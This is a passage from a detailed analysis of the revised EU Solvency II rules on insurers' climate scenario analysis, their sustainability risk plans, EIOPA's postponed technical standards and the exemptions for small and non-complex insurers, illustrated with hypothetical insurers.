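The new ORSA rules mention climate change a second time in Article 45(1a)(e), as one of the macroeconomic developments that insurers must consider. This duty applies whether or not an insurer finds climate risk material, and it prescribes no temperatures. Every insurer, including small ones, must cover it in the ORSA, though the depth of the analysis may vary with the firm's risks and size.

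A company that sells only legal expenses insurance may have no material climate exposure of its own. It still has to consider whether, for example, a run of bad harvests could raise inflation, or whether a sudden change in climate policy could lower the value of its bonds.

A supervisor can, by reasoned request, extend the analysis to risks that an insurer itself creates for the financial system. For example, if several insurers stopped covering the same flood plain at once, house prices there could fall and local banks could lose money on mortgages. An individual insurer's Article 45a analysis might not reveal this, so in recital 26 the European Parliament and Council expect supervisors to aggregate the results from the insurers they ask and to tell those insurers what to consider in future assessments.

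### No technical standards of its own

Article 45a does not instruct EIOPA to draft technical standards, so no binding text is planned to define "material", "long-term" or "significantly higher". Article 44, on sustainability risk plans, does require EIOPA to draft standards, which must specify how the plans interlink with Article 45a. Those standards could therefore slightly affect the scenario analysis, but they concern the management of sustainability risk. The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (December 2025) likewise noted that the Directive already required the climate analysis, while the rules on managing sustainability risk still lacked detail.

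EIOPA could fill the gap with non-binding guidelines, but it has been trying to reduce their number. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, reports that EIOPA consulted on deleting around 83 of 294 guidelines, including some on the ORSA, because the revised framework made them redundant or insurers already followed them. The shortened set is due to take effect on 30 January 2027, the same day as Article 45a.

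For now, the main official aids to interpretation are the 2021 opinion and EIOPA's *Application guidance on climate change materiality assessments and climate change scenarios* (2022), which adds case studies. A supervisor can use both to interpret the undefined terms, but it cannot, for example, treat the opinion's preference for 1.5°C as law.

### When the analysis is poor

Because Article 45a is part of the ORSA rules, supervisors will check compliance with it in their regular review of each insurer. Several supervisors are likely to press for more than the minimum. Mondaq's *ESG in the insurance sector* reports that, before Article 45a applied, Luxembourg's supervisor told insurers it expected their next ORSA reports to cover climate risk in more depth, with specific stress tests and long-term assessments. EIOPA's *Consultation on the proposal for revised Guidelines on supervisory review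 process* (2025) also proposed extending the guidelines that supervisors use for these reviews to cover emerging risks.

A supervisor that finds an analysis inadequate can ask the insurer to explain its threshold, scenarios or assumptions, and can require it to fix the deficiencies. The supervisor can also have insurers run a stress test that the supervisor designs, so that they cannot pick convenient scenarios. If an insurer still does not comply, Solvency II provides for administrative and financial measures, and national law sets the details. According to recital 60, supervisors should also be able to impose preventive measures when an insurer breaches regulatory requirements, after assessing each case individually.

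None of this automatically raises the insurer's capital requirement, which Article 45(7) keeps separate from the ORSA. Article 37 allows a capital add-on for bad governance, but only if the failings prevent the insurer from properly identifying and managing its risks and other measures are unlikely to fix them within a reasonable time. One weak climate analysis would rarely meet that test, though refusing for years to do one might.

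Compliance with Article 45a depends on the quality of the analysis, not the severity of its result. The insurer in the example has complied even though its ratio falls to 90% in one scenario, and its actual requirement stays at €200 million. Its supervisor can ask what the board intends to do about the finding. A competitor that dismissed climate risk in two sentences would have broken the rule, even with a ratio of 250%.

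Climate change can still affect capital through other rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) requires insurers to have internal procedures against relying too heavily on past data where climate trends matter, both when they value their obligations to policyholders and when they calculate capital requirements with an internal model. The Commission says in a recital that plausible climate scenarios "may" be necessary for this, but the law firm Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) lists them as part of the duty. An insurer that finds a rising trend in flood claims during its Article 45a analysis could hardly ignore it in its valuations.

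EIOPA must also regularly review the standard formula's parameters for natural catastrophes in light of climate science. If the Commission raised the flood parameters on EIOPA's advice, the insurer in the example would need more capital for the same policies, regardless of the results of its own scenario analysis.

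## Sustainability risk plans and the missing technical standards

Running its two climate scenarios shows an insurer roughly how climate change could cost it money. The amended Article 44 of Solvency II also requires it to set targets for such risks, in what EIOPA calls a sustainability risk plan. This duty also starts on 30 January 2027. The legislators left most of the detail to technical standards, which EIOPA must draft and the Commission may adopt. But the Commission has postponed the standards until at least October 2027, so insurers will have to base their first plans on the Directive and whatever non-binding material they can find.

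### What the Directive requires

Article 44(2b) requires an insurer to develop a plan for the financial risks that sustainability factors create over the short, medium and long term, and to monitor whether it is carrying out the plan. These risks go beyond climate change. In Solvency II, a sustainability risk is any environmental, social or governance event that could harm the value of an insurer's investments or liabilities. A collapse in fish stocks could qualify, as could a corruption scandal at a company whose bonds the insurer holds.

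The targets must be quantifiable. "Reduce our exposure to flooding" would probably fail this test, while "cut the sums we insure on flood plains by 20% by 2032" would pass. Article 44 sets no minimum ambition, so a target that only stops an exposure from growing could be enough. It also does not require insurers to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

EU climate policy matters here mainly as a source of financial risk. The plan must address the risks of the transition in light of EU and national objectives, particularly the European Climate Law's commitment to climate neutrality by 2050. If governments pursue that goal seriously, an insurer that still holds a lot of oil and coal bonds in 2040 could lose heavily on them. When setting its targets, the insurer must also consider recent reports from the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, and measures "prescribed by" it. That wording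 is odd, because the Board is an independent panel that advises the EU and cannot prescribe anything. An insurer presumably complies if it can explain how the Board's reports affected its targets, or why they did not.

Some companies also publish a plan under EU accounting law for making their business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. An insurer that reports on sustainability under that law must keep this plan consistent with its risk plan, including the actions on its business model and strategy. The methods and assumptions behind its other public commitments must also match those in the risk plan. For example, an insurer could not announce that it will stop covering coal mines by 2030 while its risk plan assumes income from them until 2045.

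Article 44(2d) requires insurers to publish their quantifiable targets every year. Article 44(2e) exempts an insurer from writing its own plan if a parent company with its head office in the EU has drawn up a group plan that covers it. Under recital 32, the group plan should reflect all relevant aspects of the subsidiary. A French parent could therefore write one plan for its Italian and Polish insurers, but if floods are the Polish firm's main risk, a single sentence about them would hardly be enough. An insurer whose only parent is in the United States must write its own plan.

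### How a plan differs from an Article 45a analysis

An Article 45a analysis tests what would happen to the business in a given climate scenario. In a sustainability risk plan, the insurer commits itself to targets and actions. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024) illustrates the difference with investments in sectors such as oil, gas, mining and transport. It also includes the transition plan, in which a company sets out how it will cut emissions:

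| | ORSA, including Article 45a | Sustainability risk plan | Transition plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the insurer measures | How a fall in the value of these investments would affect its solvency | How much it has invested in these sectors, and what the investments would be worth in different scenarios | The emissions it finances |
| Example of a target | Manage transition risks that could damage solvency | Limit these holdings in line with its risk appetite | Halve emissions per euro invested by 2030 |
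| Example of an action | Take steps to soften the effect on solvency | Reduce the holdings by a set percentage over a set number of years | Stop financing fossil fuels by a set date |

The three overlap because selling oil bonds could serve all of them. But a company could sell every oil bond it owns, meet all its emissions targets and still fail because of floods.

The hypothetical property insurer from the previous section shows how scenario analysis could lead to a plan. An 18% fall in the value of its €100 million of carbon-intensive shares and bonds would cause a material loss of €18 million. The insurer could aim to reduce the holding to €70 million by 2030 and €40 million by 2040, when the value would have to fall by 45% to cause the same loss. It could also aim to reduce the cost of a severe flood, based on projected maps for the 2050s, from €40 million to less than €18 million by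 2040. It might do this by buying more reinsurance and selling fewer policies in the lowest-lying districts.

The insurer would have to publish these targets every year, but not the 90% solvency ratio that prompted them. Outsiders may still learn more from the targets than from the insurer's short statement on whether its climate exposure is material.

### EIOPA's draft standards

Article 44(2c) told EIOPA to draft standards on four subjects: methods for managing sustainability risks, the contents of the plans, how supervisors should approach them, and what insurers should publish. EIOPA released its draft for consultation in December 2024 and took comments until 26 February 2025. Under the draft, an insurer would have worked through five steps:

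1. Write a "narrative" that describes how sustainability risks could affect its business, including the climate pathway it has in mind. This step requires no estimate of losses.
2. Examine which of its investments, products, sectors and locations are exposed, and decide which risks are material.
3. Evaluate the financial impact of each material risk in at least two scenarios.
4. Set quantifiable targets for the material risks over the short, medium and long term.
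5. Choose actions to meet the targets, and decide in advance what to do if it misses them.

The plan would have documented all of this, along with the insurer's governance arrangements, gaps in its data, and how its pay policy accounts for sustainability risks.

**Link to the ORSA.** The plan's materiality assessment would have determined which risks the insurer had to analyse in depth in its ORSA, and the results would have informed its targets. Climate change scenarios had to be in line with those the insurer uses for Article 45a. EIOPA acknowledged that no standard scenarios were ready for most other sustainability risks. It suggested that insurers could begin by adding biodiversity loss to their existing scenarios in the areas it affects most, such as agricultural insurance.

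EIOPA again declined to set a materiality threshold, but insurers would have had to document the assumptions behind the thresholds they chose. An insurer that treated every risk below 20% of its own funds as immaterial would at least have had to justify that choice in writing.

**Time horizons.** The draft was more specific about time, where EU texts disagree widely:

| Text | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
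| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EIOPA's 2021 opinion (examples) | 5 to 10 years | About 30 years | About 80 years |
| EIOPA's 2022 guidance (example) | 1 to 5 years | 5 to 10 years | 10 years or more |
| EU corporate sustainability reporting standards | Up to 1 year | Up to 5 years | More than 5 years |
| EBA guidelines for banks | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | At least 10 years |
| EIOPA's draft standards | 1 to 5 years | 5 to 15 years | At least 15 years |

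A loss that an insurer expects in seven years is therefore short-term in the opinion, medium-term in the draft standards and long-term in the reporting standards. The draft also made 2030 and 2050 compulsory dates, so a plan written in 2027 would have had to look at least 23 years ahead. Because the draft tied the plan's climate scenarios to those under Article 45a, it would in practice have given supervisors a minimum horizon for both sets of scenarios.

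An annex listed metrics that every insurer would have had to calculate where relevant. Many are clearly connected to financial risk, such as flood claims by region or the share of investments in mining. Others are harder to justify, such as the average ratio of women to men on the boards of the companies an insurer invests in. EIOPA presented this ratio as a measure of market risk, but it is unclear how an insurer could use it to set a limit on losses.

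**Updates and publication.** Insurers would have repeated the risk assessments at least every three years, and without delay after a significant change in their risk profile. They would have sent the plan to the supervisor as part of their regular supervisory report, which is normally due every three years. They would also have published their targets, scenarios, metrics and actions, among other things. The insurer in the example would have had to publish its 1.7°C and 3.2°C scenarios, which Article 45a lets it disclose only to its supervisor.

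EIOPA wrote that supervisors should not judge whether an insurer's transition targets are effective, but it also wanted them to check whether the insurer's risk management strategy is aligned with EU transition targets. In principle, supervisors could do both by treating a mismatch only as a source of possible losses. In practice, an insurer might struggle to tell whether a supervisor was asking about its exposure to climate policy or criticizing it for not supporting that policy.

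### What EIOPA thought the standards would cost

The consultation paper contains no estimate in euros of what the plans would cost. The Commission's 2021 figure of less than €200,000 a year for each insurer does not cover them, because Parliament and the Council added the plans later. EIOPA said that binding requirements could create administrative work, which might raise premiums, and that a common list of metrics might miss a particular insurer's risks.

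EIOPA argued, as it had about its 2021 opinion, that the standards would require only what insurers should already be doing. This is hard to reconcile with a binding list of metrics and with the administrative burden that EIOPA acknowledged.

EIOPA compared binding requirements with non-binding guidance and with no further rules, giving each option up to two plus signs per objective. Binding requirements scored higher than guidance on effectiveness but the same on efficiency. EIOPA nevertheless concluded that binding requirements were "to some extent, more efficient", which its scores support only in comparison with no further rules.

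The draft had some support outside EIOPA. The Actuarial Association of Europe reports in *Consultation on the RTS for the management of sustainability risks* (2025) that it broadly supported a principles-based and proportionate approach, though it also raised concerns. The campaign group ShareAction welcomed the draft but urged EIOPA to take "a truly long-term view". It also supported EIOPA's use of double materiality, which here means that insurers consider both how sustainability problems affect them and how their own effects on people and the environment could cause them financial losses.

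### The Commission postpones the standards

On 6 October 2025, EIOPA published the Commission's letter to the EU's financial supervisory authorities on giving lower priority to detailed financial rules (*European Commission's letter to the ESAs and AMLA*, 2025). The accompanying list names 115 measures, including the standards on sustainability risk plans, that the Commission considers "non-essential" and will not adopt before 1 October 2027.

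According to the legal blog network LexBlog, the Commission thought that adopting all these measures would place an excessive administrative burden on its own departments. This concern about workload is weak evidence about whether insurers or supervisors need these particular standards. The list also covers several acts on corporate sustainability reporting, so the Commission did not single out insurance.

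The letter could not change the Directive. The duty to keep a plan under Article 44(2b) does not depend on the standards, and EIOPA's deadline of 29 January 2026 for submitting a final draft remained in the law. If EIOPA had met that deadline, the Commission would have had to decide within its usual three-month limit, long before October 2027.

EIOPA does not appear to have published a final draft by the deadline or since. On 6 August 2026, someone used its public question service to ask where the "overdue" standards were and when they would be available. EIOPA's *Q&A 3630* (2026) lists the question as rejected, which leaves open whether EIOPA had sent the Commission a draft privately. That seems unlikely, because EIOPA was still finishing and publishing other standards six weeks after the letter. On 17 November 2025, it published its *Final Report on draft RTS on liquidity risk management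 plans* (2025), which covers another new duty in the amending Directive.

Insurers have campaigned for legislators to delete the plans, but the Commission does not appear to have published a proposal in 2026 to repeal Article 44(2b). Unless legislators act very quickly, the duty will begin on 30 January 2027 as scheduled.

The standards could follow eight months later at the earliest, but the Commission has not promised to adopt them then. Even if it did, Parliament and the Council could take up to six months to consider an objection. An insurer with a December year-end will probably write its first plan, and publish its first targets in spring 2028, before any standards apply.

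### What insurers have to work with

The postponement matters more for some parts of the plan than for others:

| Question | EIOPA's draft standards | Rule from 30 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long is the long term? | At least 15 years, with 2050 included | No number |
| Which risks need targets? | Material ones | No express limit, but targets must be proportionate to the risks |
| Which metrics must the insurer use? | At least those in a binding list, where relevant | The insurer chooses |
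| How often must it update its assessment? | At least every three years | No interval specific to the plan |
| What must it publish? | Scenarios, metrics, targets, actions and more | Targets, every year |

The second row could cause trouble for an insurer that finds no material sustainability risks. The draft would not have required it to set any targets, but Article 44(2b) requires every plan to include them and has no express exception for such a firm. A sensible supervisor would probably accept a very modest target, such as a limit that the insurer already meets comfortably.

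It is also unclear whether insurers must set interim milestones. Article 44(2c) states that plans must include specific timelines and intermediate targets, but it does so in its instructions to EIOPA on what the standards should cover. Without the standards, an insurer could argue that a single target for each horizon is enough. That argument is weaker for a distant target, since an insurer with a 2050 goal and no earlier target would struggle to show that it is monitoring progress.

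**Public reporting.** On 29 October 2025, about three weeks after the list appeared, the European Commission adopted changes to the main Solvency II delegated regulation. Debevoise dates their publication to 18 February 2026, and the law firm Ashurst expects them to apply from 30 January 2027. They add Article 297a, which sets out the sustainability information that an insurer must give market professionals in its solvency and financial condition report.

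Article 297a requires an insurer to publish the elements of its plan that Article 44 calls for, "including relevant quantifiable targets". Article 44 leaves those elements to be specified in the standards that the Commission had just postponed, so for now the targets are the only elements of the plan that insurers must publish. Article 297a also requires an insurer to say whether it publishes a corporate transition plan and to link to it if so. An insurer can use the same report for its disclosures under two other EU laws on sustainable finance if it puts all the sustainability information together.

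Under EIOPA's draft, insurers would have submitted their plans through the regular supervisory report, with Article 309 of the main delegated regulation as one place for a summary. The Commission has since deleted Article 309, and its new rules on what the report must contain about business performance and governance do not mention the plans. An insurer must still report any other material information about its governance. Supervisors can also still regularly demand other information that the board has prepared, so a supervisor that wants to see the plan can ask for it.

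EIOPA finished new reporting templates in March 2026. Its *Final report on supervisory reporting and public disclosure requirements under Solvency II* (2026) contains draft amendments to two sets of technical standards and supports the Commission's aim of cutting reporting burdens by at least 25%. EIOPA's summary of the changes does not mention sustainability risk plans. Even a template for these plans would only give insurers a place to enter a target, without helping them with the harder task of deciding what the target should be.

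EIOPA had aligned its draft closely with the EU's corporate sustainability reporting rules, partly because those rules then covered a broad range of insurers. But its opinion of 16 February 2026 counts "most insurance undertakings" among the companies outside the scope of the reporting standards (EIOPA, 2026). Those insurers will usually no longer have to match a published corporate plan, though they must still be consistent with any other public commitments.

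Insurers may also find it harder to get data. EIOPA had expected them to rely largely on sustainability reports from the companies they invest in, but many firms outside insurance have also left the reporting system. EIOPA warned that simplification should not compromise the quality and availability of data or weaken the management of sustainability risks. Insurers can use estimates, as the draft standards allowed, but their targets will then rest on weaker evidence.

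Insurers already have some rules and guidance to work from. Since August 2022, their risk managers have had to identify sustainability risks, and their actuaries have had to consider the effect of those risks when giving an opinion on underwriting policy. EIOPA's 2021 opinion and 2022 guidance can help with climate scenarios, but neither explains how to set a target. The 2024 consultation draft is still the most detailed model for a plan. It has no legal force, and an insurer that follows it may have to change its plan if the final standards differ. But it is probably the safest starting point, because it shows what EIOPA wanted supervisors to look for.

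The rules for banks offer another possible model. The legislators gave the EBA an almost identical task but asked for guidelines instead of technical standards, and the EBA planned to finish the guidelines by early 2025. An EU authority can issue guidelines itself, but the Commission must adopt technical standards. By choosing binding standards for insurers, the legislators also allowed the Commission to delay them.

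EIOPA could write guidelines for the plans on its own initiative, but none seem to have appeared. In January 2026 it adopted revised guidelines on supervisory review, which, according to Mondaq, add processes for newly emerging risks. These guidelines are for supervisors and help insurers only indirectly.

### What supervisors can do without the standards

The amended Article 44 also requires supervisors to ensure that insurers have strategies, policies, processes and systems for managing sustainability risks over all three horizons. These risks remain on supervisors' agenda despite the postponement. Mondaq reports that supervising them is one of EIOPA's two core areas of focus for 2026, and that Irish insurers can expect their central bank to focus on them too.

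A supervisor should have little difficulty acting against an insurer that has no plan, or whose plan has no measurable targets. It would be much harder to prove that a 12-year horizon is too short, or that a target is too weak because it only keeps an exposure at its current level. National supervisors may well judge such cases differently, and groups with insurers in several countries will be the first to notice the differences, unless one group plan covers all their insurers.

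## Exemptions for small and simple insurers

The smallest insurers are outside Solvency II, and the amending Directive enlarges that group by raising the main ceilings to €15 million of annual premiums and €50 million of technical provisions (money set aside for what an insurer owes or expects to owe policyholders). For some insurers above those ceilings, it creates a "small and non-complex" category with lighter duties and an exemption from climate scenario analysis. Chambers' *Proportionality on Paper*, a commentary from a legal publisher, considers the new category a more important change than the higher ceilings.

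### Who counts as small and non-complex

Article 29a sets separate tests for life and non-life insurers. An insurer must have passed every test that applies to it in each of the two financial years before its classification:

| | Life insurers | Non-life insurers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Life technical provisions of up to €1 billion | Annual premiums of up to €100 million |
| Profitability | No test | Claims and expenses below 100% of premiums after reinsurance, on average over three years |
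| Interest rate risk | Capital charge of up to 5% of technical provisions | No test |
| Investment risk | Capital charges of up to 20% of total investments | Same |
| Lines of business | No test | Up to 30% of premiums from aviation, shipping, goods in transit, credit and suretyship |
| Premiums from other member states | Below either €20 million or 10% of the total | Same |
| Reinsurance accepted | Up to 50% of premiums | Same |
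| Capital | Meets the Solvency Capital Requirement | Same |

An insurer with substantial business of both kinds must pass both sets of tests. Insurers that calculate their capital requirement with an internal model cannot qualify, however small they are. The parent company of an insurance group can qualify only if the whole group counts as small and non-complex.

Captives, which insure companies in their own group, can qualify more easily. A captive that fails the tests in the table still qualifies if it covers almost nobody outside the group and sells no compulsory liability insurance. A chemical company's captive could therefore collect €300 million a year in premiums for insuring riverside factories and never have to run a climate scenario. There is a reasonable case for this, because if the captive failed, the loss would fall mainly on the group that owns it rather than on households.

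### How an insurer gains and loses the status

Classification is close to automatic. An insurer now notifies its supervisor that it meets the criteria and encloses the evidence. It also declares that it plans no disqualifying strategic change in the next three years, and lists the forms of relief it expects to use. According to EIOPA's *Technical advice on the implementation of the new proportionality framework* (2025), the new system responds to concerns that supervisors had applied proportionality too rarely and too inconsistently in the first years of Solvency II.

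The supervisor then has two months to object, on only three grounds: the insurer fails a criterion, does not meet its capital requirement without certain transitional reliefs, or holds more than 5% of its home country's life or non-life market. The last ground matters only in small countries, because an insurer with no more than €100 million in non-life premiums can exceed 5% only if the national market is smaller than €2 billion. If the supervisor does nothing, the insurer gets the status when the two months end.

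Supervisors have four months to review notifications made in the first six months after 30 January 2027. An insurer that notifies on the first day may therefore have to wait until the end of May. If it completes its ORSA in April, it would strictly have to do the full scenario analysis, unless the supervisor confirms its status sooner. Insurers that already used other forms of relief by January 2025 may keep them for up to four financial years without going through this process, but that rule doesn't cover the climate exemption, which is new.

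An insurer that stops meeting a criterion must tell its supervisor without delay. It loses the status only if the failure lasts for two consecutive years, and the loss takes effect from the following financial year. For example, an insurer whose premiums first exceed €100 million in 2028 and stay above that level would keep its exemption until the end of 2029. But an insurer that starts using an internal model loses the status from the next financial year.

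The calculations should not be much of a burden. EIOPA (2026) published technical specifications in April that identify which figures in insurers' existing supervisory reports to use for each test.

### What the exemption covers

Article 45a(5) exempts small and non-complex insurers from specifying climate scenarios, analysing their impact and reviewing them, but not from the materiality assessment. A small insurer can therefore conclude that climate change seriously threatens its business and still have no duty to work out how serious the threat would be under different paths of warming.

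This is looser than EIOPA's 2021 opinion, which exempted no insurer because of its size. After January 2027, a supervisor could hardly cite the opinion to demand something that small insurers "shall not be required" to do under the law. It can still insist on a serious ORSA, because the general duty in Article 45 to assess long-term risks still applies to small insurers.

The status also lets small and non-complex insurers disclose less to the public. They may leave the descriptive content out of the part of their solvency and financial condition report meant for market professionals, as long as they publish a full report every three years. The statement on material climate exposure is in that part, so it may appear only once every three years. The shorter part for policyholders should still appear every year.

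Small insurers have no comparable exemption from sustainability risk plans. Article 13(43) lists the articles that contain relief for small insurers, and Article 44 on risk management is not among them. A small insurer must write a plan with quantifiable targets unless a group plan covers it. Its targets and actions need only be proportionate to its sustainability risks, but the same is true for every insurer. EIOPA's technical standards must take particular account of small insurers, so they could eventually simplify the plan's contents, but they could not remove a duty that is in the Directive itself. The Commission has postponed these standards.

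Oddly, a small insurer with a large flood exposure must set a numerical target for reducing it, but does not have to run the analysis that would help it choose a sensible number. It must also publish the target every year, because the lighter reporting rules do not override Article 44(2d), but it may wait three years between statements that its climate exposure is material.

The European Commission's 2026 delegated regulation includes a rule against over-reliance on past data. The rule has no exception for small firms, so they may still need climate scenarios to value their existing obligations. For a flood insurer with one-year policies, however, these scenarios may cover only the next year or so and are no substitute for one that runs to 2055.

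### A flood insurer that qualifies

A hypothetical regional mutual insures homes, farms and shops against flood and storm along one river and the nearby coast. It collects €80 million in premiums a year, all in its home country, and pays €20 million of that to reinsurers. In an ordinary year, claims and expenses come to 92% of the €60 million it keeps. It invests mostly in short-dated government bonds and does not reinsure other insurers. Its own funds are €90 million against a Solvency Capital Requirement of €60 million, a ratio of 150%.

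The mutual meets every condition in Article 29a, including the limit on lines of business, which restricts aviation, shipping and credit insurance but not cover for natural disasters.

On today's flood maps, a severe flood would cost the mutual €18 million after reinsurance, or 20% of its own funds. On projected maps for the 2050s, the same kind of flood would cost it €45 million, or half of its own funds, and cut its solvency ratio to 75%. The larger property insurer in the earlier example would lose €40 million in such a flood, or only 11% of its own funds. The larger insurer must analyse two scenarios, while the mutual is exempt even though it is far more likely to fail.

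The criteria miss this because none of them measures climate exposure. Size, profits, investments and lines of business are reasonable signs of whether an insurer is simple to run and supervise, as the mutual is, but a simple insurer can still have a very concentrated risk. A similar problem arises with life insurers because the standard capital charge on a corporate bond depends mainly on its credit rating and duration. A portfolio full of oil company bonds can therefore carry the same charge as one full of hospital bonds.

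The profitability test responds to climate damage only after it has happened. If the severe flood came in 2029, it would add 30 percentage points to that year's ratio of claims and expenses to premiums, raising it from 92% to 122%. The three-year average would be 102% in both 2029 and 2030, so the mutual would fail the test two years in a row and lose its status from 2031. Its scenario duty would therefore begin about two years after the flood. If its ratio in ordinary years were 88% rather than 92%, the average would peak at 98% and the mutual would keep the exemption.

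The Commission's 2021 cost ceiling of €200,000 a year, which covers more than scenario analysis, would be 0.25% of the mutual's premiums. For an insurer with €16 million in premiums, it would be 1.25%. Exempting the smaller insurer is easier to justify, at least if its risks are ordinary.

### Could "serious concerns" reach it?

Under Article 29c(2), a supervisor with "serious concerns" about a small insurer's risk profile can ask it in writing to stop using one or more forms of relief. The climate exemption is one of them, so in principle the supervisor could bring the mutual back under the scenario duty. The article gives three situations in which a serious concern exists:

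- The insurer no longer meets its Solvency Capital Requirement, or may fail to meet it within the next three months.
- Its system of governance is not effective.
- Material changes in its risk profile could lead to significant non-compliance with the criteria for small and non-complex insurers.

The first does not fit, since the mutual has 50% more capital than it needs and its problem is decades away. The third fits only slightly better. The mutual has always been a flood insurer, and a supervisor would struggle to present a slow rise in flood risk as a material change. Even if the supervisor could show such a change, it would also have to show that the mutual might significantly fail one of the tests, most likely the one for profitability.

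Governance is the most promising route. If the mutual's own assessment showed that floods could wipe out half its capital and the board ignored this, a supervisor could plausibly call its governance ineffective. But if the board took the finding seriously, bought more reinsurance and set a good target in its sustainability risk plan, that argument would fail. The power therefore seems to cover insurers with large climate exposures only if they are badly run.

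The three situations in Article 29c(2) seem better read as a complete list, because the legislators wanted small insurers to be able to rely on their status, and an open-ended power would undermine that. A supervisor might argue that they are only examples, since the article says that a serious concern "shall be considered to exist" in them without saying that it can exist nowhere else. Recital 16 gives supervisors slightly more room, since it mentions any material change in risk profile without linking it to the criteria, but a recital cannot widen the article much.

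The supervisor can also include the mutual in a stress test or ask it for a voluntary scenario analysis. Insurers choose which forms of relief to use, so a sensible flood insurer might decline this exemption.

### Why larger insurers cannot get the same relief

EIOPA recognised that fixed criteria would misclassify some insurers, because they are applied without assessing each insurer's risk profile. It was concerned about insurers that are simple in practice but fail one of the criteria. Article 29d lets these insurers apply to their supervisor for relief, case by case.

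However, the list of relief available this way is shorter. It covers less frequent reporting, less frequent ORSAs and policy reviews, combined management roles, simpler valuation of some life policies, and exemptions from macroprudential analysis and liquidity plans. It omits the climate exemption in Article 45a(5). EIOPA's advice likewise includes that exemption among the measures for small insurers but not among those that others can request.

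Article 29d also allows supervisors to approve additional relief that the Commission creates in delegated acts, so the Commission could in theory have remedied the omission later. It has not done so in Articles 327b to 327g of the amended delegated regulation, which set conditions for approving several forms of relief, none of which concerns climate scenarios. It is also doubtful whether the Commission could use a delegated act to waive a duty that the Directive itself imposes.

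The size limits in these conditions are generous. A larger insurer can generally qualify with up to €12 billion in life technical provisions or €2 billion in non-life premiums, and a supervisor can approve firms above those limits if their risk profile is low enough. The industry federation Insurance Europe had wanted such criteria to remain non-binding guidance. The European Commission instead put an exhaustive list of conditions in the regulation, to limit the grounds on which supervisors can refuse relief.

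An insurer with €1.5 billion in premiums may therefore get permission to carry out its ORSA every two years, but not to skip climate scenarios. The permission could even make it run the scenarios more often than an insurer that carries out an ORSA every year, which can run them every three years. If the insurer produces ORSAs in 2027, 2029 and 2031, leaving the scenarios out of the 2029 one would create a four-year gap, which is longer than the permitted three. It would have to run them every two years or produce an extra ORSA.

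The recitals do not explain why the legislators left climate scenarios off the list. One plausible reason is that larger insurers without material climate exposure already do not have to produce scenarios. A larger insurer that acknowledges a material exposure cannot then ask for an exemption because it is otherwise simple. That seems right, and the same rule would have been reasonable for the flood mutual.

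### How many insurers qualify, and the 2030 review

The Directive doesn't limit the combined market share of small and non-complex insurers. The 5% test for that status applies to each insurer separately, whereas the insurers that supervisors exempt from some regular reporting may together represent no more than 20% of the national market. In a country with many small mutuals, a large part of the flood insurance market could therefore be exempt from scenario analysis. EIOPA's April 2026 announcement doesn't estimate how many insurers will qualify or what share of the market they hold.

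Once the rules apply, supervisors will have to tell EIOPA each year how many small and non-complex insurers use each form of relief, and EIOPA will publish the numbers by country. Those numbers will not show how many insurers the exemption spares from scenario analysis, because an insurer with no material climate exposure may list the exemption without needing it. Supervisors can find this out by checking the materiality assessments in the ORSAs they receive.

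EIOPA must report to the Commission by 31 January 2030 on how the criteria affect policyholder protection, financial stability and fair competition, and consider changing them where appropriate. By then, a typical small insurer on a two-year cycle will have completed one or two ORSAs under the new rules. If many of these insurers report material flood or storm exposure, EIOPA could propose a limit on natural disaster cover like the existing one on aviation and shipping. But a small flood insurer would then lose all its other relief too. It would be better to amend Article 45a(5) so that the exemption ends where climate exposure is large relative to own funds.

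## Arguments for and against a legal duty

The organisations that lobbied on the Solvency II review disagreed about what EU law should add to the general duty to assess long-term risks, though few denied that climate change matters to insurers. The Commission, Parliament and several campaign groups wanted specific duties. The insurance industry thinks existing rules are largely enough, although it has come to accept scenario analysis. Some campaigners think an assessment achieves little unless it affects how much capital an insurer holds, and EIOPA partly agrees with them about fossil fuel investments.

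### The case for a duty in law

Supporters of a legal duty first point to how few insurers used scenarios to assess climate risk without one. When EIOPA published its opinion in April 2021, it announced that only a minority did so, usually over a short horizon (IEU Monitoring republished the announcement). Solvency II already required insurers to assess long-term risks, but most had evidently not taken up scenario analysis in response to that general wording.

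The Association of Mutual Insurers and Insurance Cooperatives in Europe (AMICE) found this evidence weak. In its *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion* (2021), AMICE pointed out that EIOPA had not given the dates of the ORSAs in its survey, or said whether insurers had been able to change their processes in time. The criticism is fair, because if many of the ORSAs predated EIOPA's first advice on climate scenarios in September 2019, they reveal little about how insurers respond to advice. But the Commission thought the law itself was unclear, so its argument did not depend on guidance having failed.

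The second argument is that an insurer planning three to five years ahead has little reason to study climate risks unless someone requires it to. In the recitals to its 2026 delegated regulation, the Commission calls these risks "long-term in nature, non-linear and systemic" and therefore hard to estimate from past data alone (Europalov, *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/269*, 2026).

AMICE replied that insurers can adapt over time because climate change is gradual, recent claims feed into each year's premiums, and insurers can buy more reinsurance or change their investments. It said this works unless the planet faces a "global cascade of tipping points". By making that exception, AMICE concedes part of the Commission's case, since a non-linear risk may not arrive gradually. Annual repricing also doesn't help a life insurer that fixed its premiums 20 years ago, or protect the value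 of the oil company bonds an insurer holds. AMICE argued that market prices already reflect climate risk, but it also warned that institutional investors could create systemic risk if they all shifted to low-carbon investments at once.

AMICE's better objection was that scenarios spanning decades may not be worth running. It called any quantitative outlook beyond ten years "pure speculation" and reported that a French exercise looking that far ahead had produced no insightful results. Worse, it said, speculative scenarios could give insurers "a false feeling of control".

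Supporters can answer the first half of this objection. A scenario is not a forecast, EIOPA let insurers new to the analysis work qualitatively, and Article 45a prescribes no figures. AMICE agreed that long-term climate risks are relevant to the ORSA and thought insurers could assess them qualitatively. The two sides were therefore closer than the tone of its response suggests. The worry about false comfort is harder to dismiss, because a board could easily read a solvency ratio of 150% in 2055 as a prediction, and Article 45a does nothing to prevent this.

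The third argument for a legal duty is equal treatment across countries. EIOPA issued its opinion under a mandate to build consistent supervisory practices, and its *Consultation on the draft Opinion* gave convergence between supervisors as an aim. But national supervisors can ignore an opinion without saying so. An insurer with a demanding supervisor may then pay for analysis that a competitor in another country avoids. A directive at least gives all supervisors the same minimum to enforce.

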